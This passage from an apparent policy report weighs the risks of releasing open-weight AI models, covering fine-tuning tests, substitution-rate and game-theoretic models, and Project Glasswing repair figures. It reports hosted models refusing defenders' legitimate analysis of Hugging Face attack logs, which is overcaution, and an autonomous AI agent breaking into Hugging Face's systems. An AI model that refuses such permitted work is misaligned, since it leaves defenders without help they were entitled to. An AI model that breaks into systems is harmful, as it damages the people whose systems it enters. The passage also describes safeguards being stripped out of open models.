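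The hacking results were weaker still. The extra training made little difference, and without hints the model failed every attempt to break into simulated networks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly and giving up too early on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code at home, but not while trying to stay hidden on a live network.

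This is much better evidence than the released model's refusal rate. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio helped run further tests and found that the altered model performed about as well as o3, a model OpenAI hosts that is below the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training, so they probably understated what people could already do and overstated what gpt-oss added. They may also have understated the absolute danger, since a determined attacker could collect more data or build better tools around the model.

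### How small additions accumulate

Suppose every new open-weight model makes a certain attack 5% more likely to succeed than the previous one. A reviewer who compares each model only with its predecessor might reasonably approve them all. But after 14 releases the attack's chance of success would have nearly doubled, and after 30 it would have more than quadrupled.

If Rₙ is the total risk after the nth release, the test measures Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁. Over N releases, these differences add up to R_N − R₀, the whole increase since the beginning, and limiting each difference does not limit their sum. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of small increases could add up to a dangerous level. One remedy is to keep comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the start of 2024. Another is to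 set a capability level that no open model may exceed without further safeguards, whatever else is available.

The moving baseline is still the right one for some decisions. If an equally capable model is already public, a company that withholds its own prevents very little misuse. But the companies together could have prevented the increase. A developer can therefore be right that its own release adds little harm even when the whole series of releases adds a great deal, and a government that regulates many developers should consider their combined effect.

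Null results also go out of date quickly. In August 2025 gpt-oss failed on every simulated network unless it had hints, and eleven months later Kimi K3 could sometimes finish a whole simulated attack. The tests differed, so the results do not measure the rate of progress, but a government still relying on the gpt-oss result by then would have been badly out of date. The biology trial has the same weakness, because Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, nearly eight months after it began, and in that time open-weight models can catch up with the hosted models a trial tests.

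### How much caution can the evidence justify?

Özcan and colleagues argue that the lack of a catastrophe so far does not prove safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. NTIA also noted that the evidence that would justify a restriction may appear only after the weights are public. Acting on incomplete evidence makes sense if the possible harm is great enough and nobody can recall the model.

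But that argument could justify withholding almost any model forever, because no study can show that a model will never contribute to a disaster. Restriction also denies people the benefits of open weights, a loss that Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge their test does not count. NTIA also warned that a ban would prevent some of the research needed to find out whether the ban was justified.

Some claims also go further than the evidence. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) write that locally run models have ended any prospect of detecting misuse for weapons of mass destruction. Developers can't see what users ask these models, but a would-be attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and authorities can watch for purchases or restrict supplies. Pan and Cheng propose taxing AI products according to how much they could contribute to such weapons, but nobody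 could set that tax without better measurement, and they concede that these effects are not fully understood and may not be exactly measurable.

A restriction is easier to defend if whoever imposes it states the harm they fear, the test result that triggered the restriction and the result that would end it. Some of the evidence can be gathered before a release becomes irreversible, as in Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3.

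## Whom does restriction delay, and what is the delay good for?

A government that restricts a model can rarely keep its capabilities from spreading forever, but it can delay some people's access to them. Whether the delay does any good depends on who has to wait and what everyone else does in the meantime. A two-year delay keeps a terrorist group from using a capability in an attack during that time, but if the people who look after a hospital's computers also have to wait, they lose two years in which they could have been fixing them.

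### Keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Schmidt and Scale AI founder Wang propose that states keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorist groups and small pariah states. Rival great powers would mainly deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's most destabilising AI projects. Terrorists are less predictable, so the plan is to limit what they can do.

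Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a group like Aum Shinrikyo could do far more damage than the cult did if an AI model guided it through designing and spreading a pathogen. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its members had limited expertise, yet they killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000.

Their plan would first require anyone selling advanced AI chips to have a licence that identifies the chips and their recipient. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip can also estimate its own position from the time that signals take to reach it from several known points. The estimate may be off by tens or even hundreds of kilometres, but it is usually accurate enough to tell which country the chip is in, and a chip in the wrong country could switch itself off.

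Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to secure model weights well enough to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak a model on principle. They don't expect companies to keep out the best state spies, because that would take years and drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They think publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a superpower, because terrorists could download a released model. They therefore suggest an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

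Developers of hosted models rely on safeguards such as refusals, filters and identity checks. A developer could give a virologist whose identity and work it had verified help that it would refuse to an anonymous new account.

Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, even if it has military or criminal uses. They reserve the strictest limits for capabilities that favour the attacker and could cause a catastrophe, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

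### Using the delay to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that AI could soon help people carry out catastrophic attacks. She doubts that governments can prevent this for long by restricting access, because the danger comes from a fixed level of capability. A model that can help a novice engineer smallpox can still do so after the frontier has moved far beyond it, and by then many more people can afford to build or run one like it.

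Toner asks us to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI chips face a similar problem if their purpose is to stop terrorists. They can make it harder for a rival to assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier training run may need, but they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

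Toner proposes instead using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They could teach operators of power and water systems about the coming attacks, build the newest models into defensive software, and plan how to recover from successful attacks. To guard against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and expand capacity to make vaccines.

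She also wants to lengthen the buffer. One way is to keep new frontier models private for a while, as many developers already do. Another is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier so that preparation can start before models have them, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with laboratory work.

Toner is closer to Hendrycks and colleagues than her title suggests. The April 2025 version of their paper calls non-proliferation "not a permanent solution" and says it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile equipment, although Toner reads them as wanting to block access indefinitely. Both sides therefore want delay and preparation, but they disagree about how long a delay is realistic and how much surveillance it would justify. Tracking every advanced chip might be acceptable for a few years, but as a capability becomes cheaper, governments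 would have to track more and more ordinary hardware to get the same protection.

The buffer may also be short. Toner wrote that open-weight models follow the frontier by months or years, and in July 2026 AISI put the lag for hacking at four to seven months. That might be enough time to patch a web browser, but it is unlikely to be enough to replace the control software in a country's water systems.

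To work out what to prepare, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, trace how someone would cause harm with a capability that has already spread, then look for points at which others could interrupt it. For example, a criminal might use a model to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping that someone will give away access to confidential designs. The company can help avoid the attack by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find. It can defend against the emails that do arrive by training staff to recognise them and by letting only a few people open the most sensitive files, each time with a colleague's approval.

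The criminal may still get in and sell the designs to a foreign state, so Bernardi and colleagues also look for ways to limit the damage afterwards. The company could have mixed misleading documents in with the real ones. The foreign state may also need engineers who know things that nobody wrote down, and a government can make working for that state less attractive to them. None of these measures requires control over the AI model, and most would work just as well against a criminal who writes his emails without AI.

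But societies can be very slow to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They also warn that some damage could become permanent if nobody responds in time.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that certain attacks will outpace defence even if people prepare. A pathogen copies itself, so it can spread widely before anyone has a vaccine, and many viruses still have no cure. Flaws in critical infrastructure can go unfixed for years or even decades, because operators often can't shut down a system to install a patch, and some depend on old software whose developer has gone out of business.

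That is a good reason to want more time, but it doesn't show that preparation is useless. Protective equipment, for example, can work against a pathogen nobody has seen before. If a country needs five years to build a reasonable defence and the buffer lasts six months, it will be exposed for four and a half years. Doubling the buffer to a year cuts that to four years, which could matter a great deal if the danger is a pandemic, but the country is still exposed for most of the time. If no defence is possible, delay can only postpone the danger. The argument for keeping the restriction as long as possible is then strongest, but the capability will still become cheaper.

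### A model of who has to wait

This report has so far treated the delay as the same length for everyone. Commey gives each group its own waiting time until it finds an adequate substitute for the restricted model. The groups include sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and defenders, such as volunteer software maintainers and small organisations.

Adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λS per year, and defenders at a rate of λD. In any short period, a group still without a substitute has a chance of finding one equal to its rate times the length of the period, no matter how long it has already waited. The average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's starting values are λS = 0.95 and λD = 0.70, which give average waits of a little over a year for adversaries and about 1.4 years for defenders.

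A group's overall rate in the model is the sum of the rates for every route open to it, from theft and distillation to a competitor's open release. Criminals willing to steal weights or open fraudulent accounts have routes that a hospital doesn't, which is one reason λS might be higher than λD.

The chance that a group is still waiting for access after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model gives everyone access at once, so it matters only to groups that would still have been waiting. If the capability is worth q to a group, release adds q·e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability at time t.

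If the model is equally useful to both groups and q is 1, then after one year release has added e^(−0.95), or about 0.39, for the adversaries and e^(−0.70), or about 0.50, for the defenders. The adversaries gain less because they would have had a 61% chance of finding a substitute by then anyway, compared with 50% for the defenders. On these numbers, restriction holds back the defenders more than the adversaries.

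Small changes can reverse that result. Adversaries gain more than defenders once the model is over about 28% more useful to them. Commey's starting values make it about 16% more useful to adversaries, which brings the gains to roughly 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. The result also depends on defenders being slower to find substitutes. In another of his examples, defenders find them much faster than adversaries do (λD = 1.5 and λS = 0.2), and release adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders.

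Opportunistic attackers have to be counted separately. They won't train or steal a model, so their rate is close to zero and release gives them nearly the full q. A restriction could therefore keep a capable hacking model away from thousands of petty criminals even if it barely slows a foreign intelligence agency.

The model also assumes that the groups' waiting times are independent, which may be its least realistic feature. One of the most likely substitutes for a restricted model is another company's open-weight model, which everyone can download on the same day. If most people are waiting for the next open release, restriction delays attackers and defenders by about the same amount, and the difference between them is how quickly each can get the downloaded model working.

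Restrictions can also hinder defenders who already have access to a hosted model. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for download. Its staff asked hosted frontier models to help analyse the attack, but according to Commey, the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines to finish analysing more than 17,000 recorded actions. OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to an internal research model it had been testing with reduced safeguards.

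Nobody knows how often hosted models block defenders' requests in this way. A developer might avoid the problem by verifying emergency teams in advance and relaxing its filters for them. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a vetted model on their own machines as a fallback, but following this advice doesn't necessarily require anyone to publish a frontier model.

### When release does more good than control

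Whether to release a model depends on both who gains more from release and how much harm or protection each group produces with what it gains. Commey shows that under certain conditions there is a threshold for λS, the rate at which adversaries find substitutes. It is better to release the model than to keep it under control only when λS is above this threshold.

The calculation has two parts. Let H be the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the start, with later harm counting for less. Let B be the net value of everything else that release changes. It includes the gains to defenders and ordinary users, minus the misuse by opportunistic attackers and any lasting loss from being unable to recall the weights.

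Control doesn't prevent all of H, because the adversaries will find a substitute sooner or later. It prevents the share ρ/(λS + ρ), where ρ is the discount rate, the speed at which future harm loses weight in the calculation. Release is therefore better when

B > H · ρ/(λS + ρ).

The right-hand side shrinks as λS rises, because control prevents less harm when adversaries can quickly get the capability elsewhere. Solving for λS gives a threshold of ρ(H/B − 1).

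Commey uses a discount rate of 0.35 a year. If H is twice B, the threshold is 0.35, and release is better if adversaries would take less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If H is five times B, the threshold is 1.4, and release is better only if they would take less than about eight and a half months on average.

Sometimes there is no threshold. If B is zero or negative, release is never better than restriction, even if every sophisticated adversary already has the capability. B could be negative if opportunistic attackers would do more damage than defenders could prevent. If B is larger than H, release is better even if adversaries would never find a substitute.

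People often argue for releasing a model on the grounds that China, or some other rival, has one just as good. If so, withholding the model no longer denies the rival anything. But officials still have to ask whether B is positive, and that depends mainly on people other than the rival.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also give selected defenders access to an AI system before releasing it publicly. In Commey's model, this defender-first window works if the defenders put their protections in place before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute.

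Let μ be the rate at which defenders get protection in place and τ the length of the window in years. The chance of success is then

μ/(μ + λS) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)).

The first part is the chance that the defenders would finish before the adversaries if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side has finished by the time the window closes.

With μ = 2.5, λS = 0.95 and a one-year window, defenders need about five months on average and the chance of success is about 0.70. Leaving the window open forever would raise the chance only to about 0.72, because most of the remaining failures happen when adversaries find a substitute first. With μ = 0.5 and λS = 4, defenders need two years on average, adversaries need three months, and the chance of success falls to 0.11. A longer window would hardly help in this case, and money spent on helping defenders install protection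 would do more good.

Commey used a fuller version of the model to compare four policies a developer could adopt for an AI system: keeping it under controlled access, giving defenders a head start before releasing it, publishing its weights immediately with safeguards, or publishing them immediately with minimal restrictions. He tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Publishing immediately with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

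Safeguards do well in the model, even though a skilled attacker can strip them out, because of the assumption that they still deter many casual misusers. In the starting values, safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the AI 13% less effective for defenders. The 62% could be too high, because casual users can download a version that someone else has already stripped.

The percentages describe the combinations Commey chose to test, not the odds that a policy is right, and they change a lot when he chooses differently. Controlled access came first in 7.7% of cases with narrower input ranges. With wider ranges it came first in 32.3%, almost as often as safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

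The amount of opportunistic misuse also made a large difference. Controlled access won 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. The speed of sophisticated adversaries mattered less. Controlled access won 25.3% of the combinations in the slowest quarter of the speed range and 12.9% in the fastest.

The paper is a single-author preprint, and its inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured λS or λD for a real AI model. AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag can't substitute for λS, because it isn't based on tracking any group of attackers. The paper's model is more useful for working out what a government would need to know than for choosing a policy.

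### What Project Glasswing has repaired

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a large defender-first scheme that gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water, healthcare and communications, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The company had planned to work with the US and allied governments on the expansion.

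Choosing these partners makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with few copies of the model, because billions of people use the companies' software. But large technology companies have more security staff than almost anyone else. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software are closer to Commey's slow defenders. Anthropic mostly ran the model itself and sent these volunteers reports of the flaws it found.

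Some partners used the head start well. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in a version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, in its most important systems. A new release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual. These companies could fix their own code without waiting for anyone else.

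Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws (company figures quoted by Coopersmith, 2026, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, the same dashboard showed 5,087 reports and 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026), raising the share with patches from 6% to 12%. Anthropic still had roughly 30,000 other possible flaws to report.

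These figures allow a rough check on Commey's μ. Maintainers had at least 164 days to deal with the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. That implies a μ of at most about 1.1 a year, less than half of the 2.5 Commey assumed. With his other numbers unchanged, the chance that a one-year window works would fall from 0.70 to about 0.47.

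Anthropic says the estimate probably misses some patches that maintainers made without announcing them. The reports include minor flaws that a busy volunteer may reasonably leave alone, and some reports may be wrong, because Anthropic sent many without checking them first. The estimate also errs in the other direction. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, a flaw counts as patched once a patch has landed in the project after the report, but users are protected only when they install the patch.

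Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. That average can include only flaws that had already been patched. At the time, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

Outside researchers have had trouble checking the numbers. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the status of individual findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixes there in September, when the dashboard showed 421. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the ledger's total at 217. So over roughly two months, the dashboard's count rose by 208 and the ledger's by only 15. This may be partly because the ledger lists only some of the findings and Anthropic updates it in occasional batches, but outsiders can't confirm that.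 VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Garrity also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. By November the ledger listed about 1,654 findings as duplicates, nearly eight times as many as it listed as fixed. Every duplicate takes up some of a maintainer's time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning tool were not vulnerabilities.

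It isn't clear that early access made the difference. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without publishing the details. The Firefox result is some evidence against him, although Mozilla's two searches covered different versions of the browser. But people can do a lot without the restricted model. By Anthropic's own figures, in the three weeks after it launched a scanning tool for business customers, those companies used Opus 4.7, which was generally available, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, with staff paid to do it.

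Several open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. The company now funds work to help them sort through reports, and according to *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it intends to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches to users. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house meant to check reports of flaws found with AI, rank them and pass them to government and infrastructure defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for repairs.

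The software industry usually keeps a newly found flaw private for up to 90 days so that developers can fix it. Anthropic plans to shorten this to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline may push well-staffed companies to act sooner, but volunteer maintainers who already have more reports than they can read may miss it.

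## Why does proliferation push leading states towards tighter access, and what pulls them back?

Restricting access to a model affects others besides attackers and defenders. Rival states have to build their own version, allies may lose a tool they rely on, and the developer loses customers. A producer state can restrict access to reduce misuse, keep its lead longer and gain bargaining power over foreign users. It can open access to win market share, influence technical standards, help its allies defend themselves, let outsiders look for faults in its models, and earn goodwill.

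The leading state has the strongest reasons to restrict access. Its models reach dangerous capabilities first, when nobody can get those capabilities elsewhere, so publishing the models adds more to misuse than a similar release would six months later. They are also the models a rival would most like to have.

### What a leading state gains by restricting

In its 2024 review, NTIA considered how a rival state could use American model weights. The rival's armed forces could adapt the models to recognise targets or simulate combat, and run them on their own computers, where the developer could not monitor their use. Its companies could skip the cost of training and spend the money on products. Its researchers could study the models' design, as Chinese laboratories had already done with Meta's Llama to train models of similar quality. These uses would weaken American controls on chips, which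 make it harder for a rival to train a model but can't stop it from using a published one.

NTIA admitted that nobody knew how much American open models added to foreign military work. It also wrote at a time when many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. By the summer of 2026, the strongest open-weight models in AISI's and CAISI's tests came from Chinese companies, so an American release would now have to be close to the frontier to give China much that it lacked.

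A lead also gives a developer time to be careful. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a system that needs six more months of safety work after everything else is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a three-month lead has to either skip the work or let a less careful competitor go ahead. A safety measure that makes the system much slower causes the same problem. Bostrom was writing about the last stages before AI far beyond human ability, and about published code and research rather than weights, but anything that helps competitors catch up leaves the leader less time for safety work.

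A state can also use its lead to bargain. In *Weaponized interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman explain that global networks often develop a few central points with far more connections than the rest. A state with authority over one of those points can gather information from what passes through it. It can also deny an adversary access to the network, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their two main cases are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments.

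According to Farrell and Newman, a state needs effective legal authority over the central point and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. The United States appears to have both over its hosted AI models, since Anthropic shut down two of them on the day it received the June 2026 directive. A developer can also see what foreign customers ask its hosted models to do, and the developer's government may be able to demand records of those requests.

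Publishing a model's weights removes the power to cut off foreign users, because people with their own copy don't need the service. A good foreign substitute also weakens that power. If a bank abroad can replace an American model with an open-weight one that is six months behind, losing access sets the bank back by about six months. That may still matter if the bank needs the newest model to find flaws in its software, but the threat of a cutoff is weak if it uses the model for ordinary office work.

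Some bargaining power would remain after an open release, because users would still need chips to run the model. Bostrom expected that computing power and data would account for most of the remaining differences between developers if everyone had the same algorithms. A state whose companies control a large share of the world's computing power therefore gives up less by publishing a model than a state that has only the model.

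Using a chokepoint can also make it less valuable. Farrell and Newman raise the possibility that a state may overuse its chokepoints, and point out that targeted states respond. In their 2025 essay *The Weaponized World Economy*, they add that other powers can now use their own chokepoints against the United States.

### What pulls it back towards openness

Someone who can download a good American model for free has less reason to build one or choose a Chinese one. NTIA expected that widespread use of American open models would help a global technology industry grow around them instead of around a competitor's. A state that gives models away can still gain market share, because its companies may sell the chips, cloud services or support that users need.

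The effect on technical standards is less clear. NTIA thought that wide use of American models would help the United States set international norms for AI. But it also warned that governments looking for rules to copy may turn to countries that have already regulated AI, which may be more restrictive. Companies then need standards for complying with those rules, and the countries that wrote the rules are well placed to supply the standards. So a state whose models are the most widely used could still have little influence over the rules that govern them.

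The June 2026 directive cut off allies along with everyone else abroad, whereas open weights let allies defend themselves without waiting for permission. NTIA also thought that cooperation on open models could strengthen alliances, and listed South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland among the economies that actively supported such models.

Bostrom suggests that outsiders may be particularly useful for safety because they can correct developers' wishful thinking, which is more likely to persist about a system's safety than about its abilities. Developers who overestimate what a system can do soon find out, because it fails at its tasks, but they may not find out that they have overestimated its safety until something goes wrong. But outsiders don't always need the weights to be public. A developer can share its safety methods with everyone and let selected researchers examine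 the model, and Bostrom favours partial openness of this kind.

Goodwill matters because a state that expects to share in the benefits of AI even if it loses the race has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. But openness today may not create that expectation. Bostrom notes that a developer that can later change its mind has not made a credible commitment to share. A published model stays public, but rivals will worry about the next one, which its developer can keep private.

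This ability to change course can make early openness attractive to a developer that expects to restrict access later. Bostrom argues that information released long before the dangerous stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness brings its benefits and does little to reduce a future lead. A state could reasonably publish one generation of models and restrict the next without changing its view of openness.

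### Why followers give models away

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, analyse when a company or country in a race would choose to open its models. A developer that opens makes some extra progress because outside contributors fix bugs and suggest improvements, and because a better reputation helps it recruit. Its competitors also gain, because they can learn from the model and build on it. The race is winner-takes-all, so each developer cares only about its position relative to its best competitor. It opens if its own gain is larger than the amount by which its best competitor's position improves.

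As an illustration, suppose the leader has a score of 100, a follower has 70, and opening a model always earns its developer 5 points. If the leader opens its model, it rises to 105, but the follower learns enough from it to gain 20 points and reach 90. The leader has cut its own lead from 30 points to 15. If the follower opens its model instead, it rises to 75, while the leader learns little from a weaker model and rises only to 102. The gap narrows from 30 points to 27, so the follower is right to open.

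The second follower might gain 12 points from that release and overtake the first, but this doesn't matter to the first follower in the model, because only the leader's position counts. Real companies do care whether they are second or third. Mladenovic and colleagues also consider partial openness, such as publishing only the weights. A follower might then share enough to attract contributors, but not enough to lift another competitor past the leader.

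A follower's interest in opening its model can change as it catches up. If the first follower reaches 98, the leader, at 100, may learn as much as 8 points from its model. Opening would then take the follower to 103 and the leader to 108, widening the gap from two points to five, so the follower would do better to keep the model closed. Being behind matters here mainly because the leader can learn less from a weaker model. With only two developers, the calculation depends only on which of them gains more from the release, regardless of their starting positions.

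Developers also have more commercial reason to restrict a model as it catches up with its competitors. Few customers will pay full price for a hosted model that is clearly second best, so its developer gives up little revenue by making it free and may gain many users. Once the model is as good as its competitors', the developer gives up much more. A follower's government may also become more cautious as its models approach the frontier, because criminals could do more harm with them and a foreign army would find them more useful.

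Announcement 48, in which China proposed licences for models its companies had given away, seems to reflect this change of interest. But the best Chinese models were still well behind the American leader on broad tests in December 2026, so catching up is probably not the whole explanation. If China expects its companies to catch up soon, it also has some reason to act before they do.

Mladenovic and colleagues warn that their results are very sensitive to the numbers, since a small change in them can alter which competitor is ahead. They also assume that every developer knows what it and the others would gain from a release, but real developers can only guess at this.

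### A two-state example

Their model also leaves out misuse. An example with illustrative numbers shows how misuse affects the choice. Two producer states must each either open or restrict a dangerous model. Opening gives a state a benefit of 4, from market share and the other benefits. Each state suffers harm of 8 if one of them opens and 10 if both do. The second release adds only 2 because attackers can already use the first model. In another version, part of the harm falls on other countries, and each producer state suffers only 3 if one opens and 5 if both do.

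| What the two states do | Payoffs if they feel all the harm | Payoffs if they feel part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrict | 0 each | 0 each |
| One opens | −4 for the opener, −8 for the other | 1 for the opener, −3 for the other |
| Both open | −6 each | −1 each |

If the states bear all the harm, a state that expects the other to restrict access should also restrict, since 0 is better than −4. If it expects the other to open access, it should also open, since −6 is better than −8. It is therefore stable for both to restrict or for both to open, because neither state can do better by changing its choice alone. Both states prefer the outcome where both restrict, but each will restrict only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

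On these numbers, restricting is the better choice as long as the state thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will restrict. If opening earned 7 instead of 4, the state would need to think the chance was more than five in six. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as the commercial value of opening grows, even if the models become no more dangerous.

A state opens access whenever it would gain more than the extra harm it would suffer from its own release. With a gain of 4, it wouldn't release first, because that adds harm of 8, but it would release second, because that adds only 2. So officials who say that attackers can get the capability from another country anyway may be right if that country has already opened access. If it hasn't, they are assuming the outcome that both states would most like to avoid.

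*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds something similar in a model of firms that compete to advance a dangerous technology. In a version where the danger continues after a firm stops, firms already facing severe risk lose little by adding to it, because they have little left to protect. A risk that grows as they advance makes them stop, but a high, constant risk does not.

Now suppose part of the harm falls on countries outside the game, which have no say in the decision. The first release now does only 3 of harm to its own state, less than the 4 that state gains, and the second still adds only 2. Each state does better by opening whatever the other does, so they end up with −1 each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get by restricting together. Trust no longer helps, because a state that is certain the other will restrict still gains by opening. Getting them to restrict would require changing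 the payoffs, for example with a penalty for opening.

Real producer states have different interests. Suppose the leader gains only 1 from opening, because it gives up part of its lead, while the follower still gains 4. Each suffers only part of the harm. The leader restricts whatever the follower does, since it would lose 2 even from a second release. The follower opens and gets 1, while the leader gets −3. This roughly resembles the first half of 2026, when the best American models were closed and Chinese companies published theirs. If the follower's gain then drops from 4 to 2 as it catches up, opening is no longer worth the harm of 3, and both states restrict without any agreement.

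I chose those numbers to fit, so the resemblance isn't evidence that either government reasoned this way. The example also allows only two choices, but a state can sell hosted access around the world while keeping the weights at home. This wins some of the market share and keeps the bargaining power. For a leader, it may be better than either opening or shutting foreigners out. It helps a follower less, if few people would pay for its hosted model.

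### Does openness make the race itself more dangerous?

Besides misuse, there is a risk that a developer will cause a disaster by hurrying to stay ahead. Bostrom thinks openness makes this more likely by letting more competitors get close to the leader. The forum post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* argues that open models, if anything, reduce the pressure to race. The two views may be about different competitors. A free model limits what a company can charge for one that is only slightly better, so the company has less reason to spend heavily on a small lead. But a government that thought it was too far behind to compete may start spending once an open release brings its researchers close to the frontier.

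*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that each want to be first with a powerful military technology. Each state has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety lowers a state's performance, and better performance makes it more likely to win. The winner's safety level is the chance that it uses the technology without a disaster, which would harm both states equally. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a state loses if its rival wins and no disaster follows.

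In the most extreme case, the better performer always wins and both states know each other's capability. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, a lead of 0.6 leaves about a one-in-three chance of disaster. Halving the lead to 0.3 doubles that chance to two in three, because the leader can maintain only half as much safety.

If releasing an AI system helps the follower more than the leader, it narrows the lead, and in this extreme case the formula from Emery-Xu and colleagues supports Bostrom's fear. They don't model releases, however. When luck plays a larger part in who wins, a state gains less by cutting safety, so both states are more careful.

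Emery-Xu and colleagues ask whether states are safer when they know how capable their rivals are. Two states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while two that learn they are close cut safety to win. Overall, public knowledge is safer than secrecy unless small differences in performance largely decide the race. They use the missile race of the 1950s to show the danger of secrecy. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

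This is a reason to publish test results, which a state can do without publishing the weights. Bostrom is less confident, because he thinks openness about capabilities would help society prepare but could also encourage competitors to race. Both views could be right at different times. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect luck to matter most early in a technology's development and small leads to become more decisive later, though nobody has established how decisive a small lead in AI would be.

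Sharing technology with a rival could make a race safer or more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that agreements to share technology could persuade weak followers not to race. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when rivalry is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Sharing that helps it catch up might therefore lead it to use that technology. Much would depend on what the leader shared, since a hosted model for hospitals would help a follower catch up less than the weights and methods of the newest model.

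The largest disagreement comes from how researchers define a good outcome. Mladenovic and colleagues measure social welfare by total scientific progress. If everyone gains from a release, every release adds to that total, and a race in which all developers stay closed wastes progress. In the two-state example, staying closed is the best outcome because it avoids harm. Which description is more accurate for a particular AI model depends on evidence about marginal risk, which game theory doesn't provide.

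### Companies, ministries and protectionism

All of these models treat a country as a single decision-maker. But companies decide whether to publish their AI models, and governments mostly decide whether to stop them, so either can keep a model closed. Most of the best American AI models are closed, but this is weak evidence of what the US government wants, because their developers make money by selling access.

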